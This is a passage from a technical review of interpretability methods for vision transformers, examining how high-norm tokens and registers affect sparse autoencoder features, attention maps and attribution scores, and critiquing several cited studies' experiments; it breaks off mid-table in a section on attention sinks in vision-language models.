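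| DeiT-III Base | 21.5 / 10.1 | 0.900 / 0.940 | 32.3 / 10.2 |

Cosine similarity ignores length, so every token counts equally in its average. A reconstruction with a cosine of $c$ misses at least $1-c^2$ of the token's squared norm. For DINOv2 Base, a mean cosine of 0.911 corresponds to about 17 per cent, more than four times the 3.9 per cent of variance that the pooled score leaves unexplained. SigLIP 2 Base has a similar gap, with 10 per cent compared to 3 per cent. DeiT-III Base has no such gap, which fits the smaller difference in norm between high-norm tokens and the rest in that family.

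A cosine similarity of 0.999 on high-norm tokens can also be misleading, because the SAE may still lose information specific to each image. Suppose that 99% of a high-norm token's squared norm lies in one direction that is the same for every image, and the remaining 1% holds the information about the particular image. An SAE that reconstructs only the fixed direction already has a cosine of √0.99, or about 0.995, so reconstructing the image-specific part as well can add only about 0.005. A better test would subtract the average high-norm vector first and score the reconstruction of what remains.

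The DINOv2 Base row is also surprising, because Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens at that size and Baxevanakis and colleagues found a single narrow peak in the norm distribution. Both looked at the model's output, whereas *Beyond Semantics* used the second-to-last layer. It counted tokens with norms above 100 as high-norm, and an SAE needs only seven features to reconstruct them. The Base model may well have a high-norm group that disappears in the last layer, much as Jiang and colleagues saw the maximum norm fall at the end of the Large model.

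### Length also affects which features are active

The encoder scores each feature by an inner product that scales with the token's norm, so high-norm tokens can get high scores even for features that match them poorly. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations across a batch, so these scores could displace better matches on other tokens.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested this in language models. They replaced the inner product with

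$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x,w_i)+b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder's vector for feature *i*, and training sets $a$, $b$ and the feature's own offset $b_i$. With $a=1$ the score is the usual inner product, and with $a=0$ length has no effect. On the language model Qwen3-8B, training settled at an $a$ of about 0.26. The best single feature then identified a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, with an average accuracy of 80.8 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for the standard encoder. Features that only the standard SAE had learned were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of tokens as on the shortest.

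Changing the loss so that tokens of different norms contributed equal gradients barely narrowed the gap. In this setting, the encoder's score therefore explains most of the problem, and the loss calculation only a small part.

Both kinds of SAE reportedly explain about 77 per cent of the variance overall, but on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, the standard SAE scores −184 (a perfect score is 1) and its reconstructions have norms 9.5 times too large. Errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would make a pooled average far less than zero. The two scores must therefore come from different calculations, so comparing them does not show how much error a single score can hide.

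In vision models, by contrast, high-norm patches have fewer active features and better reconstructions than the average token in every row of the table above. A handful of features can account for these patches because there are few of them and they point in nearly the same direction, whereas the quarter of text tokens with the highest norms is a large and varied group. Researchers should therefore not assume that the crowding Naihin and Stambler describe happens in vision SAEs. Naihin and Stambler also report exceptions in language models, including sentiment classification, where the standard encoder did slightly better.

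### Normalising, excluding or separating the long tokens

The simplest remedy is to rescale every token vector to the same length before training. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small, giving every vector a norm of √768, and Stevens and colleagues used unit length for vision models. In the example, the six long tokens then account for 6/256 of the total squared norm, the same as their share of the tokens. Unlike reweighting the loss, rescaling also stops a token's length from affecting the encoder's score. The analyst has to store the original lengths and apply them to the reconstructions before putting those back into the model.

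Less obviously, rescaling every token to length 1 also shrinks the image information in high-norm tokens. If the sky token has 99 units in a fixed direction and one unit about the dog, rescaling reduces the dog component to about 0.01. In an ordinary token, most of the length can represent the image. The SAE therefore gains about a hundred times less from representing the dog on the sky token than on a token from the dog itself. Without rescaling, the two would count about equally once the SAE had learned the fixed direction.

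Sun and colleagues found that normalisation in language models turns tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors before attention uses them. If vision models do the same, an SAE trained on rescaled vectors receives roughly the same input as the next layer. Such an SAE is useful for studying what the model uses, but is a poor tool for finding out what a high-norm token stores.

A second remedy is to exclude high-norm tokens from training. SAE training on language models often excludes the first token, which has a very high norm in many models. In the model that *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) examines, an early MLP writes a high-norm vector at the first position, which then attracts by far the most attention. *Gemma Scope* (2024) and *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) both drop activations at the beginning-of-text token, but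 as part of a general rule that also excludes end-of-text and padding tokens. The rule protects the loss from a very high-norm vector, which may be part of why people adopted it, but it is not good evidence that they had this problem in mind.

In vision models, high-norm patches fall in different places in different images, so excluding them requires a norm cutoff rather than dropping a fixed position. The SAE is then not trained on the excluded tokens, and the features that activate if an analyst later applies it to them have little meaning. Skipping these tokens during analysis avoids that problem, but the explanation then omits any information the model routes through them.

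The third option is to train a separate SAE for each type of token. The decoder's bias can then represent what all tokens of that type share, so the features can describe differences between images. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on only the [CLS] tokens of a CLIP model. The SAE for the first layer's output used 4 per cent of its dictionary, and the one for the last layer's output used nearly all of it. This is as expected, because the [CLS] token starts out identical for every image and gradually gathers information about the image. But high-norm patches make up only about 2 per cent of tokens in the models that have them, so a separate SAE for them needs far more images to get the same amount of training data. Its features also have no direct counterparts in the SAE for ordinary patches.

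None of these papers compares the three remedies on one vision model. Based only on the arithmetic, rescaling each token looks like the best default for a general dictionary, provided that researchers also report reconstruction quality separately for high-norm and ordinary tokens. A separate SAE is better for studying the contents of high-norm tokens.

### What released vision SAEs do

Joseph and colleagues' Prisma toolkit includes SAEs for a CLIP model and a DINO model, both Base size. The CLIP SAEs come in versions trained on all tokens, on [CLS] only and on patches only, but none treats high-norm patches separately. Normalisation is an option in the training code. The evaluation tables average over tokens without grouping them by norm.

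Even so, the averages make a hidden failure unlikely in the CLIP SAEs trained on all tokens. Their reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.944 at every layer of the residual stream, and around 0.99 at most layers, which would be impossible if ordinary patches were reconstructed badly. But these SAEs use between 700 and 2,100 active features per token, so they are not very sparse. A hidden failure is more likely in SAEs that use a few dozen features or fewer, which people also find easiest to interpret.

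*CLIP-Scope?* describes eight SAEs, each trained on 1.2 billion tokens from all 257 positions in a different layer of a vision transformer. It plots the reconstruction error at each grid position and finds smaller errors near the edges than in the middle, presumably because objects tend to be in the middle. A plot by position is a poor way to look for high-norm tokens, because it mixes them with ordinary tokens at the same position in other images.

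### Features that move when the image shifts

*Beyond Semantics* also examines which features are active on high-norm tokens. It uses two crops of the same photograph, offset by one patch, so that most patches in the two crops have identical pixels but slightly different surroundings. High-norm tokens often change position between the crops. In the last layer of CLIP Base, the [CLS] token's attention to high-norm tokens moved by about 5.4 patch widths on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other tokens.

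The paper applies the same test to individual features. A feature's contextual dependency score measures how far its activation map moves between the two crops, as a share of the grid's diagonal, for the five images in which the feature is most active. Most features score low, meaning that their activation maps stay on the same pixels. Depending on the CLIP model, between 15 and 32 per cent of the features in the dictionary score above the cutoff.

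High-scoring features are much more active on high-norm tokens than on others. In CLIP Base, the group's average activation is 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on others, while the low-scoring group averages 10.4 on high-norm tokens and 31.5 on others. Subtracting the high-scoring features from the patch vectors removes most of the excess norm in CLIP Base and in the Large model at normal resolution.

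*Beyond Semantics* interprets a high score as a sign that a feature gathers information from the whole image. However, a feature that represents only the fixed direction shared by all high-norm tokens, and nothing about the image, would also get a high score, because it moves whenever those tokens move. The score therefore cannot distinguish a feature that summarises the scene from one that only detects high-norm tokens.

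Removing whole groups of features and training a linear classifier on what remains gives limited evidence about which features carry class information. For CLIP Base, ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.8 to 75.5 per cent without the high-scoring features and fell to 64.9 per cent without the low-scoring ones. This would be expected if much of the high-scoring group were a constant that interferes with the classifier. In the Large model at higher resolution, however, removing the low-scoring features raised accuracy from 80.7 to 82.9 per cent, so the remainder must contain plenty of class information. That remainder includes both the high-scoring features and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the experiment does not separate them.

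### Ablating register and outlier features

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* makes the most direct comparison between register and high-norm patch features. It uses DINOv2-Small, with and without registers, and records the residual stream at layer 8 of 12. The researchers trained one SAE on the registers, one on the 2.37 per cent of patch tokens with the highest norms in the model without registers (the "outliers"), and, for each model, one on all tokens.

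For each image, they set the five most active features to zero, decoded the rest, and ran the model on the result. They then measured how much the cosine similarity between the original and altered patch representations fell. They repeated this with the five least active features.

| Ablated features | Drop, top five (%) | Drop, bottom five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| Outliers | 0.31 | 0.28 |
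| All tokens, standard model | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |

The paper concludes that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features for keeping the model's representations stable. The second column casts doubt on this, because removing the top five features causes almost the same drop as removing the bottom five. If the top five carried important concepts, removing the bottom five should do much less damage.

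The SAE's settings may explain this. The methods describe a sparsity penalty, but according to the caption to the training results, every SAE kept exactly six active features per token. Removing any five leaves only one, and the top five and bottom five share four features. If "bottom five" instead means the least active features in the whole dictionary, nearly all of them were already at zero, so most of the 47 per cent drop came from inserting the SAE's reconstruction, not from the ablation.

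That reconstruction is poor. The SAEs trained only on registers or only on outliers produce reconstructions with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original vectors, so they miss at least 60 per cent of the squared norm. Stevens and colleagues add the missing part back when they edit a feature, but the procedure here inserts the decoded vector into the model without it. The table has no row in which the SAE is inserted and no feature is ablated, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 48 per cent is due to the features.

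The SAE for the outliers is about as inaccurate as the one for the registers, so the difference in results probably comes from the tokens' roles. Other patches attend heavily to registers, so a damaged register affects the whole image. The outliers are about six patches in 256. If all six lost all similarity to their original values and the rest stayed the same, average similarity would fall by only 2.3 per cent. A drop of 0.31 per cent is about what one would expect from disturbing a few ordinary patches.

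They may be ordinary, since the percentile cut comes from the giant model and DINOv2 Small has no high-norm tokens at its output. But a middle layer of the Small model might still contain some, given what *Beyond Semantics* found in the Base size. A histogram of the norms at layer 8 would show whether high-norm tokens are present there.

In the controls, the standard model's representations barely changed, although removing five of six features from every patch should have collapsed them. The researchers may have removed five features per image instead of five per token. Those five would be a large share of the active features when the SAE covers four registers, but a tiny share when it covers a whole image. The rows would then differ in how much was deleted, so comparing them would reveal little about the features' importance. The result does show that damaging the registers damages the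 model, but not that register features hold more important concepts.

### How many registers the model can lose

To find out why the top and bottom features gave the same result, the researchers replaced whole registers, one after another, with a mean vector. The first replacement lowered the similarity of the patch representations by about 0.01, and the second by about 0.50. They conclude that the four registers share a function and that the model can work without one of them.

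They also found that, past this point, the same five features were the most active for every image. They call this pattern a "global register signature" and suggest that it reflects a stabilising function rather than the image's content. This interpretation agrees with the evidence that such tokens work mainly as an attention bias, but it is harder to reconcile with the paper's other claim, that register features matter because they represent high-level concepts.

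The jump from 0.01 to 0.50 when a second register is replaced does not prove that the registers are redundant. One register may matter much more than the others, just as only one of the four has massive activations in the giant model. Replacing an unimportant register first and the important one second would give the same numbers. Testing each register alone and then every pair would take ten runs per image. If the registers are interchangeable, all four single replacements should be harmless and all six pairs harmful. If one register matters most, replacing it alone should cause most of the damage, and so should replacing any of the three pairs that include it.

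The effect of mean replacement also depends on which mean is used. If the drop of 0.50 came from using a single mean over all four registers, the replacement would have removed whatever distinguishes the important register from the others, including its norm.

### Labels drawn from image crops

In the same study, the researchers labeled each feature by cropping out the nine image patches whose tokens activated it most and having the vision-language model Gemma 3 describe them. The captions for outlier features mostly mentioned background and texture. The researchers therefore propose that high-norm tokens are a "texture sink", where the model puts structural information to keep it separate from object processing.

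Captions of the patches beneath high-norm tokens describe where the tokens formed, so they are not evidence of what the tokens contain. High-norm tokens form on plain patches, and a crop of such a patch will show sky, wall or grass regardless of the token's content. A token that encodes the type of an aeroplane would still be labelled "clear blue sky".

Ranking patches by activation adds to the problem because a long vector raises the activation of any feature that points even slightly in its direction. For example, a feature's top nine patches can all be high-norm tokens even though the feature is active far more often on dogs' faces. Rescaling the vectors, or drawing the examples from several levels of activation, would make the faces appear among the examples again.

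Registers pose a different problem because they don't correspond to any patch of the image. Their feature labels must come either from applying the register SAE to patch tokens, which it never saw in training, or from whole images. If register features were labeled from captions of whole images and outlier features from captions of small crops, the register labels would sound more like objects and scenes regardless of what the features encoded. The researchers checked their labels by projecting the activations into CLIP's space and comparing them with text, and found the same grouping. This check guards against quirks of Gemma 3, but it would miss the effect of the crops if the projection was trained on pairs of tokens and crops.

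The same mistake can occur without high-norm patches. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DINOv2 Base with four registers. Among the most important features for recognising rabbits, foxes and cats, they found some that are active almost everywhere except on the animal. These would look like background features in a crop or a heat map, but they disappeared from the rest of the image when the researchers masked the animal. The researchers call them "Elsewhere" features and interpret them as meaning roughly that the object is present, but not at this location.

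An analyst can reveal this by changing the image, but not by cutting out crops. They can remove the object and leave the labelled patch untouched, or shift the image by one patch as *Beyond Semantics* does. A true "clear sky" feature should stay active on the same pixels, so the label is wrong if the feature turns off when the dog is removed.

### Features found only on registers

Fel and colleagues' SAE has 32,000 features, with eight active per token on average, and explains more than 88 per cent of the variance. Separate SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features. To reduce this inconsistency, the researchers required every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

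They then asked where in the sequence each feature is active. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token position *t*, over 1.4 million images. The entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{261} p_t \log p_t$$

A feature spread evenly over all 261 positions has an entropy of log 261, about 5.6. One that is active only on the four registers has an entropy of at most log 4, about 1.4. Most features had high entropy. The low-entropy ones included features tied to one side of the image, a single feature active only on [CLS], and hundreds active only on registers. The [CLS] feature is active in every image and seems only to mark the token as [CLS].

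The register features that Fel and colleagues show respond to lighting, motion blur, the patterns of light that water casts, lens effects such as wide-angle distortion, and artistic style, rather than to objects or their parts. The properties they respond to belong to the whole photograph, so registers, which have no position in the image, seem a natural place to represent them.

These labels are based on how the images that most activate each feature look, and whole-image examples make it easy to find whole-image properties. A direct test would be to blur a sharp photograph and see whether the "motion blur" feature becomes active. Fel and colleagues did a similar test for depth-related features, removing shadows or fine detail and recording which features changed.

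The contrast between hundreds of register features and one [CLS] feature does not mean that registers hold hundreds of times as much information. The model has four registers and only one [CLS] token, and [CLS] may describe images mainly with features that patches also use. The training loss may also contribute to the contrast. Darcet and colleagues found that registers in the Large model take over the high norms. If each register in the Base model had ten times the norm of each of the other 257 tokens, the registers would hold 400/657, or 61 per cent, of the total squared norm, and the loss of an SAE trained on unscaled vectors would strongly favour giving them their own features. Training a second SAE on rescaled vectors and counting the features again would show how much of the contrast depends on norm.

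### How these findings fit with the probes

One study of register features associates them with high-level semantic categories, and another with lighting and blur. Much of this disagreement may arise because the studies define register features differently. An SAE trained only on registers describes everything in them, including any information about dogs. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on all tokens together and selected the features that occur only on registers, which would exclude a "dog" feature active on both registers and dogs. Darcet and colleagues' probes recognised most aeroplane types from a single register, so registers do contain information about objects, whether or not they have features specific to registers for it.

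The claim that outlier features represent texture and background is harder to reconcile with the probing results. In large DINOv2 models, probes classify images much more accurately from high-norm tokens than from ordinary patches. Model size could account for the difference. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that in DINOv2 Small, the highest-norm tokens are barely better than the rest for classification. If the tokens in the SAE study were only the ordinary patches with the highest norms, there is no reason to expect them to summarise the image.

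Labelling could also explain the disagreement, even with the right tokens, because the crops would have produced the same captions. The SAE also keeps six features per token and misses more than half of the squared norm, so it may never have learned directions for the class information. A probe can still recover that information by combining many small coordinates. The disagreement is therefore not good evidence against the probes.

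Researchers could run a cleaner test without the captions by training one classifier on the original high-norm vectors and another on the SAE's activations for the same tokens. If only the first recognised aeroplane types, the SAE would have lost the information. If both did, the texture labels would be wrong.

The choice of model and layer would matter as much as the method. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* mentions trained SAEs for the Small, Base and Large sizes at layers 4, 8 and 11, and plans to extend its analysis to them. In the Large model, high-norm tokens appear only at layer 17, so the activations used to train its SAEs would not include them. The Base model's layer 11 SAE is the most promising for studying these tokens, if *Beyond Semantics* found tokens with norms above 100 at that layer.

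## Effects on attention maps and input attributions

Researchers often plot an attention map to show which parts of an image a vision transformer used. This is a heat map of the attention weight from [CLS] to each patch, usually in the last layer. Suppose that in the photograph of a dog under a blue sky, 0.6 of the attention from [CLS] goes to a high-norm token on the sky, 0.3 to the dog's patches and 0.1 to the rest of the sky. The map then assigns 0.7 of the weight to the sky.

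Suppose also that one layer earlier the high-norm token drew 0.8 of its content from the dog and 0.2 from the sky, while every other token held only the content of its own patch. Through the high-norm token, [CLS] gets another 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of its content from the dog. Tracing the attention back one layer therefore assigns 0.78 to the dog. If $a_j$ is the weight that [CLS] gives token *j*, and $B_{jp}$ is the share of that token's content that came from patch *p*, the traced score of the patch is

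$$r_p = \sum_j a_j B_{jp}$$

The ordinary map is the special case in which every token contains only its own patch.

Neither figure accounts for the length of the value vectors, which the head transmits. Many sinks in DINOv2's giant model have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. If the sky token's value vector were a twentieth as long as the others, its contribution would be 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, compared with 0.3 from the dog's patches and 0.1 from the rest of the sky. Tracing these contributions back gives the dog a share of (0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03)/0.43, or about 0.75.

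The values 0.75 and 0.78 are close only by coincidence. If only 0.2 of the high-norm token's content had come from the dog, tracing the attention weights would give 0.42, while tracing the contributions would still give 0.71. An attention map doesn't show where the token's content came from or how much of it the head passes on, and an analyst needs to know both.

### The patch integration assumption

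Registers remove the bright spots from the sky, so the map of a model with registers looks like a better guide to what the model used. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether it is. They define the patch integration assumption as the idea that the model's global output is a weighted average of patch features, with [CLS]'s attention scores as the weights. In a model with registers, the attention output for [CLS] has two parts:

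$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

An attention map over the image shows only the weights in the first sum, so it can look free of artifacts even when the second sum contributes most of the output.

Lappe and Giese measured how [CLS] attention is divided in the last layer of the public DINOv2 models with registers. In the Small (21 million parameters) and Base (86 million) models, most of it went to patches. In the Large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion) models, more went to registers. The split varied widely between images in the giant model, and for some images almost no attention went to patches.

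Because registers might have short value vectors, the researchers also computed the last layer's attention output from the patches alone and from the registers alone. They compared each version with the full output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors place the same images close together and the same images far apart. If $X$ and $Y$ have one row per image, and the mean of each column is zero, then

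$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

A score of 1 means the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale. In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models got larger, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. The same pattern appeared on COCO and ImageNet photographs.

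In another test, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and then gave it the patch-only output. It did poorly with the two larger models, even when the right class only had to be among its top five guesses. They also show one photograph for which the giant model's attention map is clean, but the patch contribution has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full attention output, so the vector that the map describes is nearly at right angles to the one that the layer produced. They say the gap is not this large for every image.

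This is the main evidence that a clean map from a model with registers can still mislead. It supports that claim well because it compares what the map covers with what the layer outputs, but it is weaker evidence that registers supply the information about the image. If the registers contributed the same vector for every image, ten times as long as the patch contribution and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the full output would be only about 0.1, even though the patches supplied everything that differed between images. A classifier trained with that constant vector in its input could also fail when the vector is missing.

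CKA avoids this problem by subtracting the mean, but only if the registers' contribution is constant. Suppose a register has the same long value vector for every image, and [CLS] attends to it with weight 0.9 on one image and 0.2 on another. Its contribution then varies along one direction, and that variation can dominate CKA even if the register holds no information about the image. This could plausibly happen in the giant model, because its attention varies widely.

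Lappe and Giese argue that the registers hold image-specific information. In the giant model's second-to-last layer, the register with the highest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, so it looks constant. But a few extreme coordinates determine nearly all of that figure, and the layer normalisation before the attention block scales those coordinates down. This may explain why *SINDER* describes high-norm tokens as independent of the image, although Darcet and colleagues' probes found class information in them. At least in this layer, it also weakens the case that the next head receives only a constant after normalisation.

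### Swapping registers between images

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports swap experiments that bear on whether the models need the information in their registers. In DINOv2 with registers and in DINOv3, setting the registers to zero lowered classification accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points and segmentation by up to 30.9. But replacing them with their means, noise or registers from other images kept performance within about one point of the original on classification, segmentation and matching corresponding points between images.

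Using another image's registers is a strict control because it gives the model realistic register vectors with the wrong content. This substitution did almost no harm, so the large drop from zeroing the registers must come mostly from the unfamiliar zeros or the loss of a normal attention sink, not from the loss of information about the image.

If this also holds for the giant model, it is compatible with Lappe and Giese's finding. Their register experiment left out the residual connection, which adds [CLS]'s previous vector to the attention output. The registers could dominate what the last attention block adds to [CLS] while the classifier relies on information already there.

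### When [CLS] is nearly finished before the last layer

Lappe and Giese separately examined the residual connection in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. They compared the length of the vector that [CLS] carries over from the previous layer with the length of the patch contribution. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but in the giant model the vector carried over was far longer.

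In the three smaller models, the similarity between [CLS] at each depth and its final value jumped at the last layer, so the patches still changed [CLS] a good deal there. In the giant model, [CLS] was already very similar to its final value one layer earlier, and the last layer changed it only slightly. In a CKA comparison, patch features alone again did not reproduce the global output of the larger models.

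This finding doesn't depend on what high-norm tokens or registers store. Even if no patch has an unusual norm, a last-layer map of the giant model shows where a small late correction to the [CLS] summary came from. An analyst would need to follow [CLS] through the earlier layers to learn where the rest of the summary came from.

Lappe and Giese recommend that future models have no registers and no residual connection for [CLS]. They have not trained such a model, and they note that the change still needs to be tested for a loss in performance. For existing DINOv2 models, their results support using the last-layer maps of the Small and Base sizes to judge which patch tokens supplied the output, though those tokens may hold information from elsewhere in the image.

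### Scoring a map by its overlap with the object

To test how well attention maps match objects, Jiang and colleagues averaged [CLS]'s last-layer attention over all heads, converted it to a binary mask, and compared the mask with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The table gives three scores, all in per cent. Overlap (mean IoU) is the area shared by the mask and the outline divided by the area covered by either. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the mask labels correctly. Average precision measures how well the attention values rank object pixels above background pixels, so it does not depend on one cutoff.

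| Score | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, test-time register | DINOv2 | DINOv2, test-time register | DINOv2, trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Pixel accuracy | 76.0 | 74.2 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 91.4 |
| Average precision | 79.2 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 79.0 |

The test-time register raises OpenCLIP's overlap by 5.3 points but lowers its pixel accuracy by 1.8 points. This can happen when a mask grows. Suppose an object covers 10 pixels out of 100. A mask that covers four of them and nothing else has 94 per cent accuracy and 40 per cent overlap. A larger mask that covers all ten, plus ten background pixels, has 90 per cent accuracy and 50 per cent overlap.

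DINOv2 with trained registers has the lowest overlap and the highest pixel accuracy, which would fit a mask that covers only a small part of the object. Its lower average precision suggests that the cutoff doesn't fully explain the result. Its maps look much cleaner than the original DINOv2's but match the objects slightly less well on two of the three scores. The model comes from a separate training run, so registers may not be the cause.

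The overlap scores are also hard to interpret. If mean IoU averaged the overlap for the object and the overlap for the background, a mask with 91.4 per cent pixel accuracy would score at least 45.7, even if it missed the object completely. The score of 33.9 is below that minimum, so it presumably covers only the object.

A high-norm token can also change the whole mask by raising the cutoff. Suppose an image has 256 patches and the cutoff is the average attention per patch. A sky token gets 0.6 of the attention, 100 dog patches share 0.3, and the other 155 patches share 0.1. The average is 1/256, or about 0.0039. Each dog patch gets 0.003, so only the sky token passes the cutoff. If a test-time register takes over the 0.6 and the attention on the dog stays the same, the average over the patches falls to about 0.0016 and every dog patch passes. The mask's overlap with the dog goes from zero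 to perfect.

Overlap with the object does not measure a map's faithfulness, because it tests whether the map matches what a person would outline rather than what the model's output depends on. If Shi and colleagues are right that vision transformers use background patches as shortcuts, a faithful map should highlight some background, which would lower its overlap score. A map that highlighted the centre of every picture would score fairly well on many photographs without containing any information about the model.

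A better test would remove patches in the order the map ranks them and measure how quickly the output changes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly estimates a token's influence by discarding it, and recommends using attention maps only as qualitative visualisations.

The register swaps show that removing a high-norm token in a middle layer also removes whatever it provides to the heads as an attention sink. Removing the patch from the input is less disruptive because the model may form a high-norm token on another plain patch, but the result then measures the effect of the patch's pixels, not of the token that formed there.

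### Gradients and attention knockouts

Gradients offer a cheaper way to account for the value vectors. If $y$ is the score for the predicted class or word, and $g_i$ is its gradient with respect to a head's output at token *i*, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i^{\top} W_O W_V x_j$$

Multiplying this gradient by the attention weight $A_{ij}$ estimates how much the head's attention to token *j* contributed to the score. For a sink with a value vector near zero, this estimate is near zero, even if the sink receives 90 per cent of the attention.

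*DEX-AR* (2026), an attribution method for models that generate text about images, uses gradients of the attention maps. In a side-by-side comparison, raw attention has bright spots on uninformative background, while the *DEX-AR* heat maps mostly do not. The paper reports that the tokens at these spots have negligible gradients for words such as "cat" and "horse", and concludes that they do not causally drive the choice of word.

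The comparison is qualitative, and a gradient is not enough to support the conclusion. The formula treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, but the weights must sum to one, so it misses how the sink keeps the other weights low. A gradient is also a local estimate that can miss the effect of a large change. If a high-norm token did pass on information about the cat, its gradient could be large, but the heat map would still place that contribution on the background.

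An attention knockout tests a larger change by preventing heads from reading chosen tokens. *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025) used a knockout in a model that combines several views of a scene. In one self-attention layer, the researchers blocked the five most-attended tokens in four heads that seemed to attend to register-like tokens. The output of a probe for the scene's geometry did not change.

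The experiment supports the conclusion that this layer did not need to read global information, such as the camera's pose, from those five tokens through those four heads. The researchers go further and infer that the tokens don't store such information, but the tokens might still hold it, and other heads or layers might read it. The result is nevertheless another case where a map would show bright spots even though blocking the attention there has no measured effect.

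### Tracing a feature to the patches that cause it

Attribution can also be used to explain a sparse autoencoder feature instead of the model's final output. Han and colleagues' method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), finds the patches that cause the feature to activate.

CaFE starts from a feature's activation on one token and passes a score backwards through the SAE's encoder and the vision transformer's layers to the image. At each step, the AttnLRP method divides the score among the inputs that produced it. The resulting map, which Han and colleagues call the feature's effective receptive field, shows how much each input patch contributed to the activation.

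Han and colleagues give the example of a feature they label "Despair". Its highest activation falls on a patch of floor in the background, but CaFE traces it to a pile of spilled pills. They report that the feature is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. A crop of the most active patch would show neither the pills nor the face.

The CaFE experiments used SAEs for every layer of OpenCLIP's Large model, each trained on 500 million ImageNet patches. An insertion test started from a blank image, added patches from the original in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Adding patches in CaFE's order restored the activation much faster than ordering them by the feature's own activation. AttnLRP did better than the three alternatives tested, including plain gradients. CaFE gave a modest improvement even for features whose activation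 falls on the object they represent.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the few features active away from their causes were active only on [CLS]. The share of features active away from their causes rose in later layers and peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

The CaFE experiments did not test high-norm tokens or registers. OpenCLIP's Large model has high-norm tokens, so some of the background activations may fall on them, but ordinary patch tokens also mix information from across the image. Recording the norm of each feature's most active token would show how often background activations fall on high-norm tokens.

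High-norm tokens could also make CaFE's attributions misleading. Suppose a feature has an activation of 50 on a sky token, with 45 coming from the direction that all high-norm tokens share and 5 from information about the dog. A correct attribution would mostly highlight whatever caused the high norm, perhaps the plain sky itself, and would show little about the dog. Subtracting the average high-norm vector before tracing the rest would separate the two contributions.

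The insertion test needs similar care because its canvas is mostly blank, and high-norm tokens tend to form in plain patches. If the test follows one fixed token, adding the right patches might fail to restore the feature because the high norm has formed at another token.

### Sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the patch tokens from an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Researchers often plot the language model's attention to the image tokens to infer which parts of the picture influenced the answer. Unusual tokens in these plots can come from the image encoder or develop later in the language model.

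When Jiang and colleagues averaged the language model's attention in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B over all layers and heads, high-norm tokens from the CLIP encoder appeared as bright spots. Adding a test-time register to the encoder removed the spots. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. In one example, the cleaner map shows the model attending to the wrong person when asked about the "man closest to us". Such a map could help someone diagnose an error, although this example does not prove that the misplaced attention caused it.

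In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied sinks that develop inside the language model. They tested ten models on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures, with a box marking the relevant object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In seven models, these sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

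Two of the models, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, have the same image encoder but different language models. Sinks held 2 per cent of the image attention in the first and 24 per cent in the second, so the language model appears to be responsible for the difference. Vector length identified sinks in the Qwen3-VL models and Pixtral but not in Gemma-4, so an analyst cannot assume that the norm cutoffs used for vision transformers will find them.

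Zhang and colleagues found that a sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the text token that receives the most attention, which they call the text sink. To remove an image sink, they change only the part of its key $k_j$ along that direction, $\hat u$, setting it to the median over the image tokens:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'},\hat u\rangle\big)\,\hat u$$

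The edit keeps the token's value vector and removes only the unusual amount of attention it receives. The table shows the result for the four models that have sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt. Each cell gives the figure before and after the edit.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token (%) | Most-attended token lies on the object (% of images) | Accuracy (%) |
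|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 / 4 | 0 / 47 | 73 / 73 |
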